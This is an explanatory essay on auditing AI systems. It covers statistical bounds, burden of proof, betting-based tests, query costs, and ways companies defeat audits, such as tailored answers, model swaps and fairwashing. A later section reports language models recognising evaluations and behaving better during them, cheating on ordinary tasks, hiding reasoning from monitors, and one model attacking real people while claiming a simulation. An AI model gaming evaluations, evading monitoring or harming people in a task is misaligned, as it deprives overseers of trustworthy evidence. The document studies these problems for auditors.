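The 3 ÷ n bound assumes that the tests are independent. Thirty attempts at each of ten tasks make 300 attempts, but if the model always does the same thing on a given task, the auditor has only ten independent tests, and the bound is 26% rather than 1%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined near-zero results published by AI companies and found that the companies had counted different things. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The paper also notes that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures if the company doesn't give the number of tests or explain its rounding.

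The bound also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the judge that marks the answers misses half of the harmful ones, 300 clean verdicts are compatible with a failure rate of about 2%.

Kaur lists two further conditions for drawing conclusions about a system in use, and adding more prompts of the same kind would not help meet either. The test inputs must resemble those the system will receive, and good results must reflect a general property of the system, since a model may have learned to handle only the particular prompts in the test.

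### Who has to prove what

When an audit ends in a verdict, the auditor has to pass or fail the system on uncertain evidence. Cen and Alur treat this decision as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The auditor has to prove a violation if the null hypothesis is that the system complies with a rule, while the company has to prove compliance if the null hypothesis is that the system breaks it.

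Whether a company is presumed compliant or non-compliant can decide the outcome of an audit. Suppose a regulator lets approval rates for two groups differ by up to five percentage points, and an audit finds a gap of four points, with a 95% confidence interval from one to seven. Because the interval extends above and below five, the audit can't establish whether the gap is within the limit. The company therefore passes if it is presumed compliant and fails if it is presumed non-compliant. If more data narrowed the interval to between 3.5 and 4.5 points, the company would pass under either presumption.

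The presumption also affects how willingly a company shares data. Cen and Alur write that a company presumed compliant has little reason to share it, because a lack of evidence works in its favour. Their example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. They say the law requires "statistically significant" audits but doesn't state the null hypothesis. A statistically significant result can reject a null hypothesis but can't confirm one. If an audit presumes that a hiring tool is fair, and the tool is fair, no amount of data will reliably produce a significant result.

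An auditor can err by failing a good system, which costs the company money, damages its reputation, and may deprive customers of a useful product, or by passing a bad one, which exposes the public to the harm the audit was meant to find. Suppose a system must fail less than 1% of the time to pass. The table compares two ways of testing whether a system meets this standard.

| Rule for passing | Chance of passing a system that fails 1% of the time | Chance of rejecting a system that fails 0.1% of the time |
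|---|---|---|
| No failures in 300 tests | 4.9% | 26% |
| At most four failures in 1,000 tests | 2.9% | 0.4% |

The 300-test rule protects the public well but rejects about a quarter of systems that are ten times better than it requires. The larger audit makes both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections less likely. A company that is confident in its product therefore has a reason to pay for more tests when it bears the burden of proof.

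These error rates apply to one test. If an auditor checks 20 unrelated properties of a good system, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Cen and Alur note that repeated audits have the same problem, particularly if earlier results determine which audits come next.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Auditors like to look at results as they arrive and stop once the answer seems clear. Ordinary tests, including McNemar's test and most of the tests of model identity, assume that the auditor fixed the number of cases in advance. If the auditor looks five times at equal intervals and stops at the first result below the 5% threshold, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%, and with no limit on looks, a false alarm is eventually certain. A company that runs its own tests can exploit the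 same weakness by stopping while the results look good.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that an auditor can stop at any time. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the system treats two groups differently. After each pair of decisions, one from each group, the money changes:

new money = old money × (1 + λ × (Y₀ − Y₁))

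Y₀ is 1 if the system approved the applicant from group A and 0 if it refused, and Y₁ is the same for group B. The auditor must set λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the pair. A positive λ is a bet that the system favours group A. Suppose λ is 0.5.

| Pair | Group A | Group B | Multiply by | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1.00 |
| 1 | Approved | Refused | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Approved | Approved | 1.0 | 1.50 |
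| 3 | Approved | Refused | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | Refused | Approved | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | Approved | Refused | 1.5 | 1.69 |

The auditor declares the system unfair if the money reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the permitted false-alarm rate of 5%. If the system approves both groups equally often, the bets break even on average, so the average amount of money across many such audits stays at 1, whatever stopping rule the auditors use. At most one in 20 of these audits can reach 20, because a larger share would push the average above 1. Ville's inequality makes this argument exact. The auditor can therefore check the money after every pair without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%.

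The size of the bet determines how quickly the auditor detects a real gap. The invented bank's system in an earlier section approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B. With a bet (λ) of 0.5, the money would reach 20 after roughly 85 pairs. With the best fixed bet, about 0.38, it would take roughly 76. A bet of 0.8 would usually lose money even though the system is biased, because each loss would wipe out several wins. Chugg and colleagues' method starts with a bet of zero and adjusts it after each pair, staying between −0.5 and 0.5, so the auditor doesn't have to guess which group the system favours.

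Small gaps take much longer to detect. The expected number of pairs grows at most in proportion to:

(1 ÷ gap²) × log(1 ÷ (gap² × false-alarm rate))

Halving the gap from 20 percentage points to 10 makes the number of tests needed about five times as large. If the law allows some difference, the auditor can subtract that tolerance from each bet's result and run two games, one for each direction of the gap, with half the money in each. How quickly the auditor detects a gap then depends on how far it exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of five points, a six-point gap is about as hard to detect as a one-point gap with no tolerance.

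Chugg and colleagues compared betting with a common test that they repeated on each new batch of data. When they didn't correct for the repetition, the common test was sometimes faster than betting, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. When they corrected for it by halving the permitted false-alarm rate for each new batch, the common test was usually slower. Betting also detected the change when they replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through the audit.

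One optional step would be hard to defend in court. If the data runs out before the money reaches 20, the method lets the auditor draw a random number between 0 and 1 and fail the system if the money is at least 20 times that number. An auditor who ended with 8 units would fail the system 40% of the time, so two auditors with identical evidence could reach opposite verdicts.

### Betting on a weak spot

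The fairness test needs random pairs, or cases chosen with known probabilities so that the auditor can weight them. Adversarial testers want to choose cases freely, and they often have only 10 to 50. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows this. The auditor tests the claim that the system meets a minimum standard in every group of cases above a certain size, rather than estimating average performance.

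Suppose the standard is 80% accuracy, and the auditor bets that accuracy in a chosen group is only 60%. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. Nine wrong answers and eleven right ones multiply it by about 21.6, so the auditor can reject the claim after only 20 cases. The auditor can switch groups after any answer, but if every group meets the standard, no choice of groups gives the auditor an advantage.

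The auditor can choose any sufficiently large group but must then draw a case from it at random. A red-teaming expert who writes one tricky question has chosen the case directly. If the system fails on that question, the result shows that the system can fail, but the auditor can't count it as a winning bet, because a system that meets the standard in every group can still fail on a single question.

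Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a language-model tool that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The tool agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the researchers' standard of 83%, so it would have passed a test of average accuracy. But its accuracy across 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were. In a separate experiment with science questions, an auditor who already knew the weak spot needed only about 15 to 25 cases to prove it.

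A pass takes more work. Zhou and colleagues run a second game, which tests the claim that the auditor's search will find a weak group. Because the search might succeed later, the auditor has to set a budget of cases in advance, and the researchers prove that no valid test can do better than chance at granting a pass before the budget runs out. Even then, the pass applies only to that auditor's search, and in the experiments, auditors with poor strategies often passed systems that had a real weakness. The researchers prove that a pass shows the system is sound throughout only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weak group, and only as the budget grows very large.

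### Whether to copy the model

An auditor who wants one number, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates, doesn't need a copy of the model and can instead submit random applications from each group and subtract one approval rate from the other. Getting within five percentage points of the true gap with 95% confidence takes at most about 1,540 queries, and getting within two points takes about 9,600. These counts don't depend on how complicated the model is.

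Copying can take fewer tests if the model is simple. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) compares the two approaches for linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and approve anyone above a cutoff. An auditor can find the cutoff quickly with the halving search from an earlier section. The table applies the paper's formulas to two invented audits. It leaves out constant factors, so it shows only how the number of tests grows.

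| Method | Growth in queries | 10 inputs, error of 0.01 | 1,500 inputs, error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1 ÷ error² | 10,000 | 400 |
| Learning a linear model | Inputs × log(1 ÷ error) | 46 | 4,494 |

For linear models whose inputs follow bell curves within each group, Yan and Zhang prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method needs fewer queries than the more efficient of these two approaches. They also prove that for sufficiently complex kinds of model, random sampling is close to the best possible in the worst case. Their methods for learning the model assume that the auditor knows what kind of model the company uses. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) study a stricter goal in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* They want an estimate that would stay accurate even if the company later changed its model without changing its answers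 to the auditor's queries. They prove that if the model could fit any data, no strategy beats random sampling.

A copy can also look accurate and still give a poor estimate for a small group. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, prove this limit:

error in the estimated gap ≤ share of cases where the copy is wrong ÷ smaller group's share of the population

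If a copy's decisions differ from the system's for 2% of applicants, and the smaller group makes up 5% of all applicants, the estimated gap between the groups could be off by 40 percentage points. That would happen if all the copy's mistakes fell on the smaller group and went in the same direction. To guarantee an error of at most two points, the copy would have to match the system on at least 99.9% of applicants.

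Ajarra and colleagues' method breaks the model's behaviour into components, each describing the effect of one combination of inputs. It starts with all the combinations, repeatedly splits them into two sets, and drops any set whose total effect is small. The auditor can calculate robustness and group fairness from the large components that remain. For robustness, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to 1 ÷ error, compared with 1 ÷ error² for random sampling. For group fairness, it grows at the same rate as with random sampling.

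The experiments are less convincing than the theory. With 1,000 samples, the method's error in measuring robustness was 0.078 at one setting, compared with 0.333 for random sampling. But a random sample of 1,000 should typically be off by no more than about 0.016, so something other than chance must have affected the random-sampling result. The reported fairness errors for two of the three models are also identical on the COMPAS data and on unrelated student data, which looks like a copying mistake.

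Hartmann and colleagues use partial copies instead. They measure the gap in how well a system ranks cases for two groups, using the difference in AUC. Their program trains two models that fit the system's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap and the other with the smallest. It then queries the system on the cases where the two models disagree most. The true gap should lie between the two models' gaps, which move closer together as answers arrive. The table shows how many queries each method needed.

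| Audited system | Target error | Partial copies | Random sampling, balanced by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing jobs from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing jobs from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

A copy that reliably reproduced the system's scores would have taken roughly 500 to 750 queries, so at the stricter target the partial copies needed fewer queries than either a full copy or random sampling. The largest reduction in queries came from a detector that the researchers had deliberately made very biased. They also stopped counting queries once the average error, measured against the known answer, fell below the target. A real auditor doesn't know the answer and would have to wait for the two models' gaps to converge, which could take longer.

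*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method that learns only how the system's decisions compare between members of different groups. The number of queries depends on how complicated these comparisons can be, which settles a question that Yan and Zhang left open. Unlike a single overall figure, the method also shows which kinds of people face the largest gaps. Many different models could produce the same comparisons, so a company may accept this kind of audit more readily than one that trains a copy of its product.

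## Can the organisation under audit defeat the tests?

An organisation can defeat an audit by giving the auditor different answers from everyone else, by changing its model afterwards, or by offering a fair-looking explanation of an unfair system. The failure bounds and query counts in the previous section are valid only if the auditor tests the system other people use. Otherwise, more queries only give a more precise estimate for the wrong system. A language model can cause the same problem without anyone at the company intending it, if it detects a test and behaves better than usual.

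### Different answers for the auditor

Volkswagen's software cut emissions only when it recognised the official test. A lender that can pick out an auditor's applications could do something similar. The invented bank approves 300 people in group A and 200 in group B. It could treat its real customers as before and still show the auditor equal approval rates by changing only 100 of its 1,000 answers, for instance by refusing 50 more people in group A and approving 50 more in group B.

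Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, point out that regulators usually have to announce an audit, which gives a company time to prepare. They also cite two episodes at Meta. Scientists found inconsistencies in the data Meta supplied to Social Science One, a data-sharing programme, and a later study of Facebook's recommendations drew criticism because the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. Neither episode shows that Meta meant to deceive, but an unintended difference can mislead an auditor as much as a deliberate one.

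### How secret data limits what a company can hide

An auditor can catch some false answers by knowing roughly what a competent system would say. In Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' framework, the auditor has a set of cases with known outcomes and treats a model as plausible if it makes few enough mistakes on them:

plausible models = all models h with L(h, D) < τ

Here D is the auditor's labelled data, L measures the model's error on it, and τ is the largest error the auditor will accept. The auditor then checks whether the company's answers are plausible and whether they are fair, meaning both groups have equal approval rates.

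If the company knows which models the auditor finds plausible, and at least one of them is fair, the company can give that model's answers and pass both checks. A public dataset therefore does not help catch this kind of manipulation, however large it is.

If the data are secret, the company's best strategy is to make its answers fair while changing as few as possible. Suppose competent models get 20% of predictions about the bank's applicants wrong, and the auditor accepts up to 25%. The bank's unaltered answers contain 200 errors in 1,000. If it changes 100 correct answers, it has 300 errors, or 30%, and the auditor catches it. But if it changes the 100 answers it is least sure about, and half of those were already wrong, the changes correct 50 errors and add 50, so the total stays at 200 and the bank passes.

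The second result gives the chance of catching the company. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues picture each possible set of answers as a point in space. The plausible sets fill a ball of radius τ around the true outcomes, and the fair sets form a flat surface that cuts through the ball. The company moves its answers straight to that surface, and the auditor catches it if they land outside the ball:

P(caught) = 1 − (1 ÷ Wₙ) × [∫ sinⁿθ dθ + (δ ÷ τ) × (1 − δ² ÷ τ²)^((n − 1)/2)]

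The integral runs from 0 to arccos(δ ÷ τ), and Wₙ is the same integral from 0 to π/2. Here n is the number of queries, and δ is the distance from the true outcomes to the nearest fair set of answers. The paper prints a minus sign before the last term, but that can give probabilities above 1, and the geometry requires a plus. With 100 queries, the chance is about 20% if δ is a tenth of τ and about 75% if δ is a fifth of τ. With 1,000 queries, it is about 98% even when δ is a tenth of τ.

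If δ is zero, the true outcomes are equal across the two groups, so answers altered to look fair also look accurate, and the auditor never catches the company. The formula assumes that every plausible model is equally likely, which a real auditor cannot check.

In the experiments, more queries didn't always help the auditor. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used census records from Minnesota, where models predicted who had a job, and photographs of celebrities, where models predicted traits such as smiling. They took four methods that other researchers had developed to make unfair models fairer, and used them to alter only the answers the auditor saw, leaving the real system unchanged. The alterations could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, often the whole gap.

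The researchers then raised the number of test cases from 100 to 5,000 and measured how much unfairness a company could hide without being caught. For smiling, an easy trait to predict, the amount fell towards zero. In the other three experiments, a company could still hide some unfairness at every audit size, because competent models vary more on hard tasks and the auditor has to tolerate more errors.

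The auditor also risks accusing an honest company. The researchers set the threshold at the error rate of the best model they could train, so an honest company with an average model would fail the check. A looser threshold would protect that company but give a dishonest one more room to cheat.

### Changing the model after the audit

A company can also answer every query honestly and then switch to a model that still gives the audited answers, in case the auditor sends the same queries again. Godinot and colleagues measure how much freedom this leaves by comparing the largest and smallest gaps in approval rates that any such model could have. The gap lies between −1 and 1, so the range can't exceed 2. If the company can use any model at all:

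range = 2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested)

If an auditor tests 50 of the bank's 500 applicants in each of the two groups, the range is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. The new model has to repeat those 100 answers, but the bank can have it approve or refuse any of the other 900 applicants. To bring the range down to 0.05, the auditor would have to test 97.5% of each group. Repeating the old queries will therefore reveal a change only if the bank was careless enough to alter the old answers.

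Real models can't fit every possible pattern of answers, and Godinot and colleagues measure how close they come with a quantity called Rademacher complexity:

capacity = average, over random labels σ, of the largest value of (1 ÷ m) × Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ)

Each of m cases gets a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and h(xᵢ) is a model's answer, also +1 or −1. A model's score is the share of labels it matches minus the share it misses, and the score for a type of model is that of its best-matching model. A type that can match 80% of random labels scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and one that can match any labels scores 1.

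The researchers tried 500 versions of four kinds of model on data about income, exam results and reoffending (COMPAS), with an auditor who tested a tenth of the cases. The higher a model's capacity, the more freedom the company kept. On the income and exam data, the most flexible models came close to the worst case. On the COMPAS data, no model's capacity exceeded 0.2, and the effect was smaller.

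On the income and reoffending data, the versions that predicted best had fairly low capacity and left the company almost no freedom. An honest company that wants accurate predictions may therefore be easy to audit. But a company that wants freedom can choose a more flexible version, which reduced accuracy by less than 1% in most of the experiments. A lender that used this freedom to refuse everyone in one group would also lose good customers, so a profit-seeking company would use less than the full range.

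### Fairwashing

Fairwashing means giving a false impression that a system is fair. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical company that fears an audit and offers a simple, readable model as an explanation of its real one. The company chooses the readable model both for how closely it imitates the real one and for how fair it looks.

Such a model can match nearly all of the system's decisions and still hide much of the gap. Suppose the invented bank's explanatory model refuses 25 more people in group A than the bank does and approves 25 more in group B. It matches the bank on 950 of 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 95%, but its gap in approval rates is 10 percentage points, while the bank's is 20.

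The researchers automated the search for these models with a program called LaundryML. It produces short lists of if–then rules and looks for those with the lowest score:

score = (1 − β) × disagreement with the system + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Raising β puts more weight on fairness and less on fidelity, and λ penalises long lists. The researchers kept the lists whose gap between groups was at most half the real system's, then picked the one with the highest fidelity. On income data, the real system's predictions for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. The chosen list had a gap of 5.8 points and a fidelity of 90.8%. On ProPublica's reoffending data, the gap between racial groups was 17 points for the system and 8.0 for the list, but the list's fidelity was only 74.8%. It contradicts the system for about a quarter of the people, so it should not convince an auditor.

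Explanations of single decisions were easier to fake. For every rejected woman it considered in the income data, the program found a rule list that gave the same decision as the real system and showed no gap between the sexes among similar people.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) repeated the work with more kinds of model and four measures of fairness. Explanatory models with less than half the real system's unfairness still had fidelity above 92% on income, 96% on a bank's marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit-card default. The credit-card result matters least, because the original gaps were at most about four points. Fidelity was only slightly lower than for explanatory models built without trying to look fair. An auditor who sees 81% on the reoffending data therefore can't tell whether the company cheated or a simple model just describes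 that system badly.

The deception also worked for people whose cases the researchers hadn't used to build the explanation, and for other models doing the same task, so a company could keep using an old explanation after updating its system. The 2021 paper suggests that a better check than fidelity is to calculate how widely unfairness varies among all the explanatory models with high fidelity. If those models show gaps from 2 to 20 points, the model the company picked is weak evidence of the real gap. An auditor with the system's actual outputs should calculate the gap from those and use the explanation only as a guide to causes.

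### When the model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently during a test even if its developer wants an honest result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

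A model that recognises every test would cause an auditor no trouble if it behaved the same regardless. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a measure that roughly tracks whether a model acts on the possibility of a test, rather than just considering it. A reviewer with tools for reading the model's internal activity looks for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. Such signs appeared in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic doesn't report how far the model's behaviour changed, or whether it improved.

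An auditor can measure how much a model changes its behaviour when told it is being tested by running the same task with and without that statement. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the statement, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also avoided cheating on most of the other tasks built as traps, and then cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so an auditor who used only the traps would have underestimated its tendency to cheat.

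A clean result can be much weaker evidence if the model recognised the tests. If a model passes 1,000 random tests, the usual bound puts its failure rate below about 0.3%. But suppose it recognised 960 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves in ordinary use. Then only the other 40 are evidence about ordinary use, and the bound rises to about 7%. Even that may be too low, because the model may have recognised some of the 40 without showing it. On the other hand, a model that also suspects a test during much of its ordinary work may behave well there for the same reason, so the auditor needs to know how often the model thinks it is being tested in both settings.

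Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they leave content out unprompted. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

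An auditor shouldn't dismiss a failed test because the model thought the situation was unreal. During the AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people, it reasoned that they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for this belief. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation.

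Improvements are harder to interpret. Newer models did better in the recreated test, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Secret, realistic and repeated tests

Secret test cases are the most direct defence against a company that prepares its answers, but they are expensive because the auditor has to collect the outcomes independently. The company can also record each case the auditor submits, so a repeat audit needs new ones. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the auditor's work. The auditor can publish the method before the audit and the cases afterwards, and the company can then dispute any outcomes it thinks are wrong.

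An audit is harder for a company or a model to detect when its queries resemble ordinary use. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the company receives all the queries together and knows that they come from the auditor. If the auditor instead sends them one at a time, mixed with normal traffic, the company has less information for identifying them. For language models, the most realistic tests come from recorded conversations, but using these raises privacy problems. Realism also conflicts with adversarial testing, because the strange inputs most likely to expose a fault are also the easiest to recognise as tests.

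A single audit can't prevent later changes to the model, but repeat audits can detect them. Suppose a company runs a compliant model for three months of the year and a worse one for the other nine. If an auditor tests it without warning in two different months chosen at random, both audits fall in compliant months only 4.5% of the time (3/12 × 2/11), compared with every time if the company chooses the dates. The auditor has to use new queries each time and allow for the extra false alarms from repeated testing.

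Wider access to models could reduce the need for repetition. Godinot and colleagues argue that regulators should have more than black-box access, or should require certificates, mathematical proofs of properties such as fairness. Producing a certificate takes much more work than checking it, so most of the work falls on the company. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues are more cautious, because existing methods need the company's cooperation and work only under restrictive technical conditions. A simpler safeguard is to record a digital fingerprint of the audited model's weights and compare it with the deployed model's. This would reveal a swap but wouldn't stop a model from recognising tests.

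### Evaluators inside the companies

Some AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in September 2026 and committed the company to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) calls for American law to require such evaluators, who would have access like an employee's, as well as risk assessments, testing, audits and limits on the pace of development. He says Anthropic has started working with some embedded evaluators and that a White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry.

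Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, makes the technical case for embedding evaluators in AI companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught an incident much earlier in development, when OpenAI's agents attacked targets at Hugging Face. They also reveal little about a company's own monitoring, and a model may recognise them. Apollo is becoming an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from the idea, but its point about timing is still sound. An embedded evaluator could also compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its real work, which is important because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

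Companies have good reasons to worry about secrecy and security. An evaluator with an employee's access might see unreleased models, training methods and even the weights. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and each additional person with access is another target for thieves. Companies can limit the risk with background checks, secure rooms and confidentiality agreements, but agreements that protect trade secrets can also prevent evaluators from telling the public about unfavourable findings.

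The terms of an audit can give the company control over what reviewers see and publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept its conclusions. Publishing these terms helps readers judge the review, but if the company had vetoed it, they might have seen neither the review nor its terms. METR agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for evaluators and expects different terms in future.

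Critics doubt that voluntary openness goes far enough. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei proposes embedded evaluators as the answer, but the problem remains if the company chooses them and controls what they publish. Birhane and colleagues would count evaluators hired this way as internal auditors. Evaluators who work beside the staff and need the company's goodwill to stay may also become less critical. A law could address this by having a regulator appoint the evaluators and by guaranteeing their right to publish, with a narrow exception for security.

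Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of hype and "regulatory capture", the charge that a company wants rules that suit itself. The charge has some substance, because a large developer can afford to host evaluators more easily than a small one. Applying the duty to host evaluators only to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but it would also leave out lenders and the makers of court risk scores. Their auditors would still have to rely on secret data and unannounced tests.
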